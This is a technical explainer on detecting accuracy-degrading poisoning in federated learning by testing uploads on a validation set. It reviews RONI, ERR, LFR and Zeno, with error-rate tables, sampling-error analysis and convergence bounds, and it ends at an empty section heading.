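# Testing uploaded models to detect accuracy-degrading poisoning in federated learning

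## Federated learning, poisoning, and what a performance check measures

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate parties without requiring them to share that data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which merges the copies into a shared global model. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages are good training data for image classifiers and predictive keyboards, but few people want to upload them. Hospitals that want a common diagnostic model without exchanging patient records have a similar problem.

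Federated learning depends on the clients' good faith, because a client can upload a harmful model to damage the global one, and the server has no access to the data behind it. One defence is a performance check, in which the server tests each upload on a validation set, a set of labelled examples that it keeps and nobody trains on. The server then rejects or down-weights the uploads that do badly.

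### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Even the small digit-recognition network that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, used in their first experiments had 199,210 of them. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each one the current parameters. Each client then takes a small batch of its own examples, computes which change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch (the loss is a continuous measure of how wrong the predictions are), moves a short step in that direction, and repeats, often for several passes over its data. It uploads the result. The server takes a weighted average,

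w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the model from client k, n_k the number of examples that client holds, and n the total. The next round starts from w_new. Some systems upload only the difference between the trained parameters and the ones the client received. That difference is the client's update, and under averaging it makes no odds which of the two the client sends.

Averaging the parameters of two trained models does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either original model when the two had started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either when they had started from the same parameters. Federated learning matches the second case, because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

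Client data also vary a good deal. The photographs on one person's phone are not a representative sample of everyone's, and some people take far more than others. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed".

### Why one client can do harm

By design the server sees neither a client's data nor its training process, as Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, stress. It therefore cannot retrain a client's model to see whether the upload is genuine. Non-IID data make matters worse, because honest uploads already differ a lot from one another and a dishonest one has room to hide among them; Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, give this as a main reason why detection is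 hard. Encrypting the upload does not help either. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, point out that an attacker can tamper with an update on the client before encryption. (Some deployments also use secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which rules out testing them one by one.)

In principle, a single malicious client can do any amount of damage. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server merges uploads by any fixed weighted sum, one such client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything, through malice or a fault.) The proof makes the strong assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the other uploads. The weakness does not depend on that knowledge, though, because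 an average places no limit on the size of any one term.

Wang and colleagues claim that averaging over many participants offsets the effect of a single malicious client. This seems to contradict the previous claim, but they can both be true because the effect depends on the size of the upload. If one client in a thousand sends an upload of ordinary size, it barely changes the average, but enormous values can still shift it. Enormous values are easy to spot, so the harder cases for a defender involve uploads that look normal, sent by several malicious clients or by one over many rounds.

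### Two aims, and some crude attacks

Poisoning attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack tries to make the global model perform worse on inputs in general. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compare the outcome to a denial-of-service attack, since the model becomes useless to everyone, and suggest a commercial competitor as a plausible attacker. A targeted attack tries to cause chosen errors on chosen inputs while keeping accuracy normal elsewhere. One form is a backdoor, where the errors appear only on inputs that carry a particular feature.

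Bhagoji and colleagues demonstrated the second on a small scale. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes. The malicious client wanted one particular sandal classified as a sneaker. After three rounds the global model did so with high confidence, and it still went on to perform well on the validation data. Checking the global model's overall accuracy would reveal almost nothing in such a case, because the attack causes only one picture to be misclassified.

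The terminology is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues use "model poisoning" for untargeted attacks, while Bhagoji and colleagues use it for targeted ones. "Data poisoning" usually means that the attacker corrupts the training examples on a client and then lets training run normally, rather than altering the parameters directly. An attacker can use either method for a targeted or an untargeted attack.

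Papers on defences tend to reuse the same few crude untargeted attacks as test cases:

- **Flipped labels.** The malicious client trains as usual, but on wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule, so that with ten digits every 0 counts as a 9 and every 1 as an 8.
- **Reversed updates.** The client sends a negative multiple of the honest update, which pushes the model uphill on the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, illustrate it with seven updates: six cluster around the true direction, the seventh points the other way and is large, and the average of all seven ends up nowhere near the cluster.
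- **Random noise.** The parameters are random numbers. In Fang and colleagues' version they come from a bell curve fitted to the uploads the server would have received without an attack, which makes this a rather mild form of noise.

These attacks often achieve little against a server that takes some precautions. Fang and colleagues ran 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With a logistic regression classifier and a server that merged by the median, the error rate was 0.13 without an attack, 0.13 under random noise and 0.15 under flipped labels. The attacks did more damage in some other settings. On CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 images of colorectal tissue, flipped labels raised a neural network's error from 0.17 to 0.37 when the server used the trimmed mean, but left it at 0.17 with the median.

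If a performance check stops label flipping on handwritten digits, that is weak evidence that it would stop a more careful attack, because the median alone withstands label flipping there almost as well as needed. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind, are a more serious test.

### How the server merges

The median and trimmed mean just mentioned are aggregation rules, formulas by which the server turns many uploads into one model. Four of them recur:

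- **Mean:** average each parameter over all uploads, usually weighted by the size of the client's dataset.
- **Median:** for each parameter separately, take the middle value.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter separately, discard a set number of the largest and smallest values and average what remains.
- **Krum:** keep a single upload, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and discard the rest.

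*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of the median and trimmed mean. Krum comes from Blanchard and colleagues, who require that malicious clients make up somewhat less than half of the total. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, a variant that keeps several uploads instead of one, but it had no robustness proof until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

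Robust rules have a price even when nobody attacks. With a neural network on MNIST, Fang and colleagues measured an error of 0.04 under the mean, 0.06 under the median and the trimmed mean, and 0.11 under Krum. There is also a floor to what such rules can achieve. Yin and colleagues consider m clients with n examples each, a fraction α of them malicious, and a server with no data of its own. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones) they show that no algorithm can push the error in the learned parameters below the order of

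α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The second term shrinks as more clients join. The first does not, so long as the malicious fraction stays the same.

All four rules compare uploads only with one another, without testing whether a model gives the right answers on examples. With a validation set, a server can run this performance check before applying whichever rule it uses.

### Three ways to score an upload

**The uploaded model by itself.** Bhagoji and colleagues describe a server that adds client i's update to the current global model and measures the accuracy of the result on the validation set. It also merges all the other clients' updates and measures that model. It flags the upload if

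accuracy(model merged from the others) − accuracy(client i's model) > γ

where γ is a threshold that the server sets and may change from round to round.

In the averaging experiment by McMahan and colleagues, the merged model performed better than either of the two models it combined, which had been trained on random samples of the same data. A single honest upload will therefore tend to score below the merger of all the other clients' uploads, and γ has to be large enough to allow for that gap.

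**The global model with and without the upload.** Fang and colleagues instead ask what difference the upload makes to the thing the server cares about. For each client the server computes two candidate global models with its usual aggregation rule, model A from all the uploads and model B from all except this one. The client's score is

error(A) − error(B), or alternatively loss(A) − loss(B)

and a large positive score means that including the upload makes the global model worse. The server removes the c uploads with the highest scores, where c is its upper estimate of the number of malicious clients. The idea goes back to a defence for ordinary, centralised training, Reject on Negative Impact, which scores individual training examples in the same manner. It is the most laborious of the three forms, since 100 clients mean 100 extra mergers and 100 extra evaluations in every round.

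**The drop in loss after a step along the update.** Xie and colleagues start from the current global model x, take a step of size γ (here a learning rate, not a threshold) in the direction that the client proposes, and measure how far the loss falls:

score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here u is the client's proposed gradient, f is the loss on a small batch of validation examples, and the last term penalizes large updates, with an adjustable weight ρ. A high score is good. The penalty is included because a faulty update does less harm if it is small, since the honest updates can cancel it in the average.

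This score differs from the first form mainly in its baseline, which is the model as it stood before the round. An honest update should improve on that model, at least while there is still much to learn. Late in training, the improvements become tiny and honest scores should scatter around zero, some of them below it.

Whether a check measures accuracy or loss also affects what it can detect. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips from right to wrong or back. An update that slightly lowers the model's confidence on every digit may flip no predictions, but it changes the loss on every example.

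### How small a difference a check can detect

A validation set is a sample, and an accuracy measured on a sample comes with sampling error. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent examples is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for tests of language models; the formula holds for any classifier. Take p = 0.88, which is what Fang and colleagues' digit classifier achieved under the trimmed mean with no attack. Their server had 100 validation examples, so the standard error was √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side, so a measured 88% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 82% to 94%. With 10,000 examples, the size of the Fashion-MNIST set that Bhagoji and colleagues used for validation, the standard error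 falls to 0.3 points and the range to roughly 87.4% to 88.6%. A hundred times as many labels buys ten times the precision.

At n = 100, the error bar is itself approximate. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this normal approximation for test sets of fewer than a few hundred examples. The Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples, gives a range of about 80% to 93%. The correction is modest, and 100 examples are too few for a precise estimate with any formula.

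Fortunately a performance check rarely needs the true accuracy of one model. It needs the difference between two, and here the server can do better by testing both on the same examples. If the two models took separate samples, their errors would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 3.2, or about 4.6 points. On a shared sample much of the luck cancels: a batch of unusually illegible digits drags both models down together. Miller's formula for the paired case is

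SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 · SE(A) · SE(B) · r

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across examples. At r = 0.5 the standard error of the difference comes back down to 3.2 points. At r = 0.9 it is 1.5, and at r = 0.99 it is below 0.5.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of pairs of language models and found that the difference between two models' scores is usually about as noisy as a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.5. Most of those models were trained separately, whereas federated uploads all start the round from identical parameters, so they should agree on far more examples. Much of the noise Wang measured also comes from language models giving different answers when asked the same question twice, which an ordinary classifier does not do. The estimate of 3.2 points of noise at n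 = 100 is therefore on the high side for most checks.

The with-and-without comparison benefits most from pairing, since its two models share all but one of their ingredients. Unfortunately that same overlap shrinks the effect the server is looking for. Suppose the server takes a plain mean over m clients of equal weight. Then

A = B + (w_i − B)/m

so with 100 clients, including upload w_i moves the global model one hundredth of the way from B towards w_i. For uploads of ordinary size the change in loss is correspondingly small. Under Krum there may be no change at all: if the rule keeps the same upload whether or not client i takes part, then A and B are the same model and client i's score is exactly zero, however bad its upload.

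Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that one malicious upload lowers the merged model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. On 100 validation examples, accuracy can only change in whole points, so the measured effect will usually be zero, as it will for most honest clients, and a server that ranks uploads by error will be choosing among ties. On 10,000 examples, suppose the merged model with the upload (A) is wrong and the one without it (B) is right on 40, and the reverse holds on 20. The difference is 20 examples, or 0.2 points, and its paired standard error is √60 examples, or about 0.08 points, so the measured damage is roughly two and a half standard errors. If A and B were tested on separate samples, the standard error would be nearer 0.5 points and the damage would be too small to detect.

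### Where to set the threshold

A stricter cut-off makes the server reject more honest uploads that were unlucky on the validation set (false positives), while a laxer one lets more damaging uploads through. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation in data and training can push a benign update over their threshold, γ, if it is set too small.

The sampling error above gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. The estimate assumes 100 validation examples, a standard error of 3.2 points on the difference, honest uploads whose true accuracy equals the merged model's, and a malicious upload whose true accuracy is 5 points lower.

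| Threshold γ | Honest uploads flagged, per 100 | Chance that the malicious upload passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 18 | 27% |
| 6.5 points | about 2 | 68% |
| 10 points | about 0.1 | 94% |

None of these rows is a good option. With 10,000 validation examples the problem nearly disappears, because a threshold of 3 points would be nine standard errors from the honest uploads and six from the malicious one. But extra examples reduce only sampling error. If an honest client does badly because its data differ from the validation set, a larger validation set just makes the shortfall clearer.

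Instead of choosing a threshold, Fang and colleagues remove a fixed number of uploads each round, and Xie and colleagues do the same with the lowest-scoring updates. The server must then estimate how many clients are malicious, and if the estimate is too high, false positives are certain. For example, if it estimates 20 attackers among 100 clients and there are none, it will discard 20 honest uploads every round.

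## Rejecting the uploads that raise error or loss: the 2020 study by Fang and colleagues

The idea of judging a contribution by its effect on the result predates federated learning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from the mail its users receive. They found that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would switch it off.

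Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws, average the results, and discard the new message if it clearly did harm.

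They tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, and it separated the two groups perfectly. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary one reduced it by more than 4.4. Half of the mail was spam, so a validation set held about 25 legitimate messages, and a single attack message stopped the filter from recognising more than a quarter of them. The damage was this visible partly because the training set was so small that the new message made up one twenty-first of it.

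RONI failed against a different attack, which aimed to make the filter block one particular future email, such as a rival company's bid. Nelson and colleagues explain that such an attack need not visibly affect the messages the filter already has.

### From messages to models

Fang and colleagues brought the idea to federated learning in a paper at the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium. Most of the paper is about attacks, with one short section on defences near the end. In their setting the attacker alters the uploaded parameters directly, so there may be no bad training example to reject, and the server could not see one anyway. They therefore apply the test to the whole upload.

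This means each comparison takes less computation, because the server only has to merge the uploads again, whereas RONI has to train a new filter every time. But it also makes the test weaker. One upload among 100 has much less influence than one message among 21, and if 20 clients are malicious, leaving one out still leaves the other 19 in the merged model.

In Error Rate based Rejection (ERR), the server compares the merged model's error rate with and without each client's upload. Model A is merged from all the uploads, and model B from all but that client's. The client's score is A's error rate minus B's. The server discards the c highest-scoring uploads, where c is its upper bound on the number of malicious clients, and merges the rest into the new global model.

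Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) is the same procedure with loss in place of the error rate. In the third variant, the union, the server computes both sets of scores and discards any upload that either method would discard, so it removes between c and 2c uploads per round.

With 100 clients and 500 rounds, the server has to build and test 50,000 versions of model B. That is affordable for a small digit classifier, less so for a large network. (Zeno, the system of Xie and colleagues, avoids the repeated mergers by scoring a step along each update instead.)

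LFR also draws on a second defence, TRIM, which was designed for centralised training and searches for the subset of training examples on which a model can reach the lowest loss. Unlike TRIM, LFR scores uploads one at a time and never tests the effect of removing several together, which matters when the attackers collude.

Here is an invented example with five clients, c = 1 and 100 validation images. Client 5 is malicious, and client 3 is honest but has somewhat unusual data. Model A, merged from all five uploads, misclassifies 12 images and has a loss of 0.412.

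| Client left out | Images B gets wrong | ERR score (images) | Loss of B | LFR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.418 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 13 | −1 | 0.425 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 11 | +1 | 0.409 | +0.003 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0.416 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 0.391 | +0.021 |

Under ERR, the server discards client 3 because of a single image. It keeps the malicious upload because that upload made the model less confident on many images without turning any correct prediction into a wrong one. Under LFR, the server correctly discards client 5. Under the union, it discards both clients and merges the other three.

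### The test

Fang and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with a logistic regression classifier and 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious and attacked in every round. To make the data moderately non-IID, they split the clients into ten groups, one per digit, and assigned each image to its digit's group with probability one half. For validation they drew 100 images at random from the test set. This favoured the defence, because the server's examples came from the same distribution as the data used to evaluate the final model. The researchers also gave the server the value of c.

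The attacks were untargeted, and aimed to push the global model away from the direction in which honest training would take it. One version assumed that the server merged by Krum, the other that it used the trimmed mean. The attacker knew only the data and models on the malicious clients. These are the error rates of the final models, with one column for each aggregation rule that the server used:

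| Attack | Defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none, or any of the three | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Designed for Krum | none | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Designed for Krum | ERR | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Designed for Krum | LFR | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Designed for Krum | union | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | none | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | ERR | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
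| Designed for trimmed mean | LFR | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | union | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The best result was for the trimmed mean under the attack designed for it. The attack raised the error from 0.12 to 0.23, ERR reduced it only to 0.21, and LFR brought it back to 0.12. Krum's error rose from 0.14 to 0.72, and even the union reduced it only to 0.48. With the median, the error was 0.19 with no defence and 0.25 with ERR.

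Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because repeated runs evidently vary by about that much. Elsewhere in the paper, the same attacks on the same set-up give 0.70 rather than 0.72 for Krum, and 0.25 rather than 0.23 for the trimmed mean.

An attacker can choose which of the two attacks to use, so a server should judge a defence by the more harmful one. LFR looks much less effective by that measure. It lowers the trimmed mean's worst case only from 0.23 to 0.18, because the attack designed for Krum still works, and slightly better than it did without LFR. The median's worst case is 0.19 without LFR and 0.20 with it. The lowest worst case in the table is 0.18, only 0.01 below that of the plain median, which needs no validation set or extra mergers.

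Even these figures probably overstate how well the defences work. The attacker designed the uploads to defeat an aggregation rule and did not adapt them to get past ERR or LFR. The table also leaves out an attacker who knows every honest client's data and model. Without any defence, such an attacker raised the trimmed mean's error to 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the attacker in the table.

### Why loss worked better than error rate

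On 100 validation images, most clients' error scores will tie at 0, and a few will be +1 or −1 because an image happens to lie close to the boundary between two digits. The server then has to pick the 20 worst of 100 clients using perhaps three distinct values, so many of its choices will be arbitrary.

The loss in this experiment was cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right digit. Suppose including one upload lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.88. The model still predicts the right digit, but the loss on that image rises from 0.105 to 0.128. An attack that pushes the whole model in the wrong direction will cause small rises like this on many images, and these add up, so 100 images can be enough to rank the uploads.

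A larger validation set would help ERR, because it would measure the error rate in finer steps. LFR's advantage in this study therefore comes partly from having only 100 labels. But a server with few labels is realistic, because operators of federated systems tend to lack clean labelled data.

Rejecting uploads by loss (LFR) did not always work better than rejecting them by error (ERR). Against the attack designed for Krum, the two defenses had results within a percentage point of each other under both the trimmed mean and the median.

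### Why Krum stayed broken

Since Krum keeps a single upload, typically only one client out of 100 can have a score that differs from zero.

The comparison only detects harm that disappears when one client is removed, so a malicious client may not get a high score even if Krum keeps its upload. With 20 colluding clients whose uploads resemble one another, Krum may well replace the missing upload with a similar one. Models A and B are then about equally bad, and the difference between them is close to zero.

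This would also explain why the union helped here and nowhere else. If ERR and LFR are both selecting among near-ties, they will often select different uploads, so a server that discards both selections removes up to 40 uploads instead of 20. The larger set will include more of the malicious uploads, more or less by chance. Fang and colleagues report the improvement but do not test this explanation.

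### Honest uploads, and the need to know c

Against the attack designed for Krum, ERR and LFR both raised the error of the trimmed mean and the median by two to four points. Fang and colleagues' explanation is that the server may have thrown out honest uploads.

When the server rejects honest uploads, it loses training data. In this experiment, each digit had a group of ten clients that together held about half of all the images of that digit, so a server that discarded those ten clients' uploads in every round would have to learn the digit from the other half. Fang and colleagues add that both defences slow down learning from new data, because an upload that reflects something new can look malicious.

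The second drawback is that the malicious share of the remaining uploads can grow. If 20 of 100 uploads are malicious and the server discards 20 honest ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 25%. Discarding 20 at random would leave the share at 20% on average, since four of them would be malicious. The median's rise from 0.19 to 0.25 under ERR therefore suggests that the server chose worse than at random, at least in some rounds.

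All of this happened with the correct c. In the invented example above, raising c from 1 to 2 makes LFR also reject the honest client 3. Rejecting every upload with a positive score instead of using c would not help, because client 3's score is also positive. If c is too low, some attackers get through every time. The right value may also change, since an attacker may be able to register more fake clients.

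Many systems make this harder by picking a random subset of clients each round. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that a server must then allow for many more malicious clients than the average round contains. In one of their set-ups, the server picks 10 of 40 clients in each of 60 rounds. Suppose 8 of the 40 are malicious, which gives an average of two per round. If the server discards two uploads per round, at least one malicious upload will remain in about 31% of rounds, even if its scores perfectly separate malicious uploads from honest ones. To reduce that to about one round in 60, the server must discard four uploads per round, and on average two of those will be honest.

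Valadi and colleagues had LFR discard 40% of the uploads in every round of their experiments. When there was no attack and every client held similar data, this reduced accuracy only very slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because the remaining clients held the same sort of data as the honest ones discarded.

### Watching only the global model

A server could skip these mergers and monitor only the global model. If the training error suddenly jumps, the server goes back to the version from a few rounds earlier.

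Fang and colleagues considered rolling back the global model when its error jumps, and found that this does not work against their attacks. When the malicious clients attacked in every round, the global model's training error still fell until training converged, so there was no jump to detect. The model ended up worse than it would have been without the attack, but the server has no attack-free run to compare it with, and the effect of a constant attack looks much like that of a harder learning problem. Rolling back could still help against an attacker who does a lot of damage all at once.

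They also tried keeping the best global model from the whole run instead of the last one. To favor this strategy, they chose the model with the lowest error on the test set, which a real server could not do. With a neural network on MNIST, the error under attack fell from 0.75 to 0.69 with Krum and from 0.14 to 0.12 with the trimmed mean. It fell much more with the median, from 0.28 to 0.11, but this was still nearly twice the median's error of 0.06 without an attack. When the attacker knew all the honest clients' data, the error with the median stayed at 0.32.

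ERR and LFR supply the missing comparison in each round by using model B, the model that the same round would have produced without the client being tested. However, one client's share of the damage may be too small to measure in a single round, and some attackers keep it small on purpose.

### Later tests

The 2020 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, partly because attacks have improved. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier in which the attacker could not see the honest updates. The attack of Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8%, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's reduced it by 45.6%. LFR's best result, the full recovery under the trimmed mean, was therefore against an attack that was soon fairly weak compared with newer ones.

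The original results do not support Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's further claim that the union "works strictly better" than either defence alone. With the trimmed mean, the union and LFR have identical error rates, and with the median under the attack designed for trimmed mean, LFR's error rate is a point lower.

Another weakness is that the results for ERR and LFR come only from MNIST, although Fang and colleagues ran their attacks on four datasets. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which they call intrinsically robust, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. Both practices can make a defence look better than it is, though Fang and colleagues' attacks were not simplistic for their time.

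Later authors have nonetheless judged both methods fairly favourably. Valadi and colleagues call LFR one of the stronger defences against poisoning, but object to the amount of computation it needs and to its need for c. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) compares ERR with other defences, using 100 clients and an attack called Faker. It concludes that ERR detects malicious models effectively but, unlike the paper's own defence, requires clean data.

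These verdicts may not apply to the methods that Fang and colleagues tested. Both papers describe the server as measuring the error or loss of each client's model and rejecting the worst, and neither mentions comparing the merged model with and without each upload. If that is what Fang and colleagues ran, they tested a simpler check under the same name. It may well be a better check, because a bad upload's effect is much larger in the upload itself than in an average over 100 clients, and Krum's near-ties do not arise.

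In the simpler check, the server tests each uploaded model only once on the validation set and merges the ones that perform well. This can detect an attacker who mislabels a single class if the damage shows up in the score. With ten equally common classes, an upload that gets one class entirely wrong but is otherwise normal loses at most 10 points of overall accuracy, and the loss is easier to spot if the server scores each class separately. However, an honest client who has no examples of a class may upload a model that fails on it in the same way. A cut-off that suits clients with similar data can therefore reject honest clients when their data differ.

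## Ranking updates by loss: Zeno and its successors

Zeno, which Xie and colleagues presented in 2019, also tests each upload by itself. They designed it for cases where malicious clients outnumber honest ones, in which the median and Krum fail.

### How Zeno scores an update

Clients do less work per round in Zeno's setting than in ordinary federated learning. Each honest client computes a single gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) on one batch of its own examples, and sends that as its update. A round with m clients goes as follows:

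1. The server sends out the current model x and waits until all m updates have arrived.
2. It draws a few labelled examples at random. The average loss on these examples is f_r.
3. It scores every update u.
4. It discards the b updates with the lowest scores, averages the other m − b, and moves the model a step of size γ against that average.

The score is the drop in loss after a step along the update, minus the penalty on its size:

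score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first term is the same for every client in the round, so it does not affect the ranking. (Gauntlet, a system for training language models with open participation, uses a related score.)

In an invented example, a model has one parameter x, currently 10, and loss x²/2, so its loss before the round is 50. The example uses γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.002.

| Update | u | New x | New loss | Drop in loss | Penalty | Score |
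|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Reversed | −10 | 11 | 60.5 | −10.5 | 0.2 | −10.7 |
| Oversized | 150 | −5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 45 | −7.5 |

The oversized update would rank first without the penalty. It lowers the loss in this toy case, but with a real network such a long step is risky when only a handful of examples support it.

The proof that Zeno works also needs the penalty because the server scores updates one at a time but applies their average, and two updates that each lower the loss can raise it when averaged. For example, if the model is a little way down one side of a hill in the loss, one update may lead further down the same side while another takes a long step over the top into the valley beyond. Both lower the loss, but their average may land on the summit. This cannot happen if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so the proof then works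 with ρ = 0. For other losses, ρ must be large enough to penalize such long steps heavily.

In theory, neural networks need a fairly large ρ because their losses are non-convex. Xie and colleagues still suggest a small one, assuming that the loss is roughly convex near the current model. A large ρ would make the ranking depend more on the size of the updates and less on how they change the loss.

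### When most clients are malicious

Suppose that 12 of 20 clients send the same harmful update. For each parameter, the two middle values are then always among the 12 identical ones, wherever the other eight fall, so the median is exactly the harmful update. Krum also fails, because it selects an upload with close neighbours, and each of the 12 copies has 11 neighbours at distance zero.

A better method of comparing the uploads would not help, because nothing in their values identifies the group of eight as honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies this problem for statistical learning in general. When at most half of the data are genuine, a learner can either return several candidate answers or use a small amount of trusted information to choose between them. Zeno's validation examples provide this trusted information. An update's score depends on how it changes the loss on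 those examples, and does not rise because other clients sent the same update.

When a server picks a random subset of clients each round, some subsets will have a malicious majority even if most clients overall are honest, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and 10 picked per round, this happens in about 4% of rounds. In those rounds, an aggregation rule that uses only the current uploads cannot reliably tell honest clients from malicious ones.

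### Why the server draws its examples last

If attackers knew the validation examples in advance, they could fit an update to them and damage the model everywhere else. Xie and colleagues prevent this by drawing a fresh set in every round, after the updates have arrived. Attackers may know what kind of data the server draws from, but they can't know the specific examples when they choose their updates. For any one update, the change in loss on the sample therefore equals, on average, the change in true loss.

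A fixed validation set, such as the 100 images that Fang and colleagues used for ERR and LFR, gives no such protection if its contents leak.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem concerns the true loss F, of which f_r is an estimate. It assumes that:

- the validation loss is unbiased, so that f_r equals F on average
- the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters do, and there is also a limit on how sharply the loss can curve downwards
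- honest updates equal the true gradient on average, with variance at most V and mean squared length at most G
- b is at least q, the number of malicious or faulty clients, and less than m.

It assumes nothing at all about the malicious updates. With a learning rate γ of at most 1/L, and ρ = βγ²/2 for a large enough β, each round satisfies

E[F(new x)] − F(x) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

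The first term on the right is the progress made in the round, which is larger where the loss is steeper. The last term shrinks with the square of γ, so a small learning rate makes it negligible. The middle term shrinks only as fast as the first, so lowering the learning rate does not reduce it relative to the progress. Once the slope is shallow enough, the middle term offsets the progress and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

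The proof compares the ranking of all updates with a ranking of the honest ones alone. Adding malicious updates to a ranking can only push honest ones down, so the update at each position in the honest ranking scores no better than the update at the same position in the full ranking. The server accepts the top m − b updates, and since b is at least q, at least m − b updates are honest. Each accepted update therefore has an honest counterpart that scores no better, so a malicious update can be accepted only if it does as well on the validation sample, size penalty included, as some honest update. The rest of the proof applies the usual analysis of gradient descent to the honest counterparts.

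This is also why b must not be too small. If b is less than q, the server accepts more updates than there are honest ones, so at least q − b malicious updates enter the average, however low their scores are.

### The price of overestimating b

The floor depends on how well the server guesses the number of malicious clients. With m = 20 and q = 12, the middle term (leaving out the factor γ) comes to:

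| b | Updates kept | (b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)² |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1 × 8 × V/64 = 0.125V |
| 13 | 7 | 2 × 8 × V/49 = 0.33V |
| 15 | 5 | 4 × 8 × V/25 = 1.28V |

Overestimating the number of malicious clients by three makes the term ten times larger, partly because the server averages fewer updates, so less of their noise cancels. The updates it keeps are also not a random sample from the honest clients, so the proof has to allow for the noisiest ones being ranked highest.

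Some of the tenfold increase arises because the proof uses a looser bound than it needs. The expected squared errors of all eight honest updates add up to at most 8V, so the average of any five of them has an expected squared error of at most 8V/5. The theorem halves this quantity, which gives a bound of 0.8V at b = 15. That is still more than six times the value for a correct guess.

With no attackers (q = 0), raising b from 0 to 4 increases the term from 0.05V to 0.39V. But setting b too low removes the guarantee altogether, so when q is uncertain, the server should err on the high side.

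Rules that compare uploads only with one another have the same asymmetry. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that if such a rule allows for fewer malicious clients than there are, its error can be arbitrarily large. If it allows for f̂ malicious clients and the true number f is no higher, the best achievable error among n clients is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, this fraction is 0.33 if the rule allows for 4 and 1 if it allows for 8.

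Zeno's need for b is a practical drawback, as the need for c was in ERR and LFR. *ByGARS* (2020), which proposes a rival method, leaves Zeno out of its experiments partly for this reason.

### A gap in the proof

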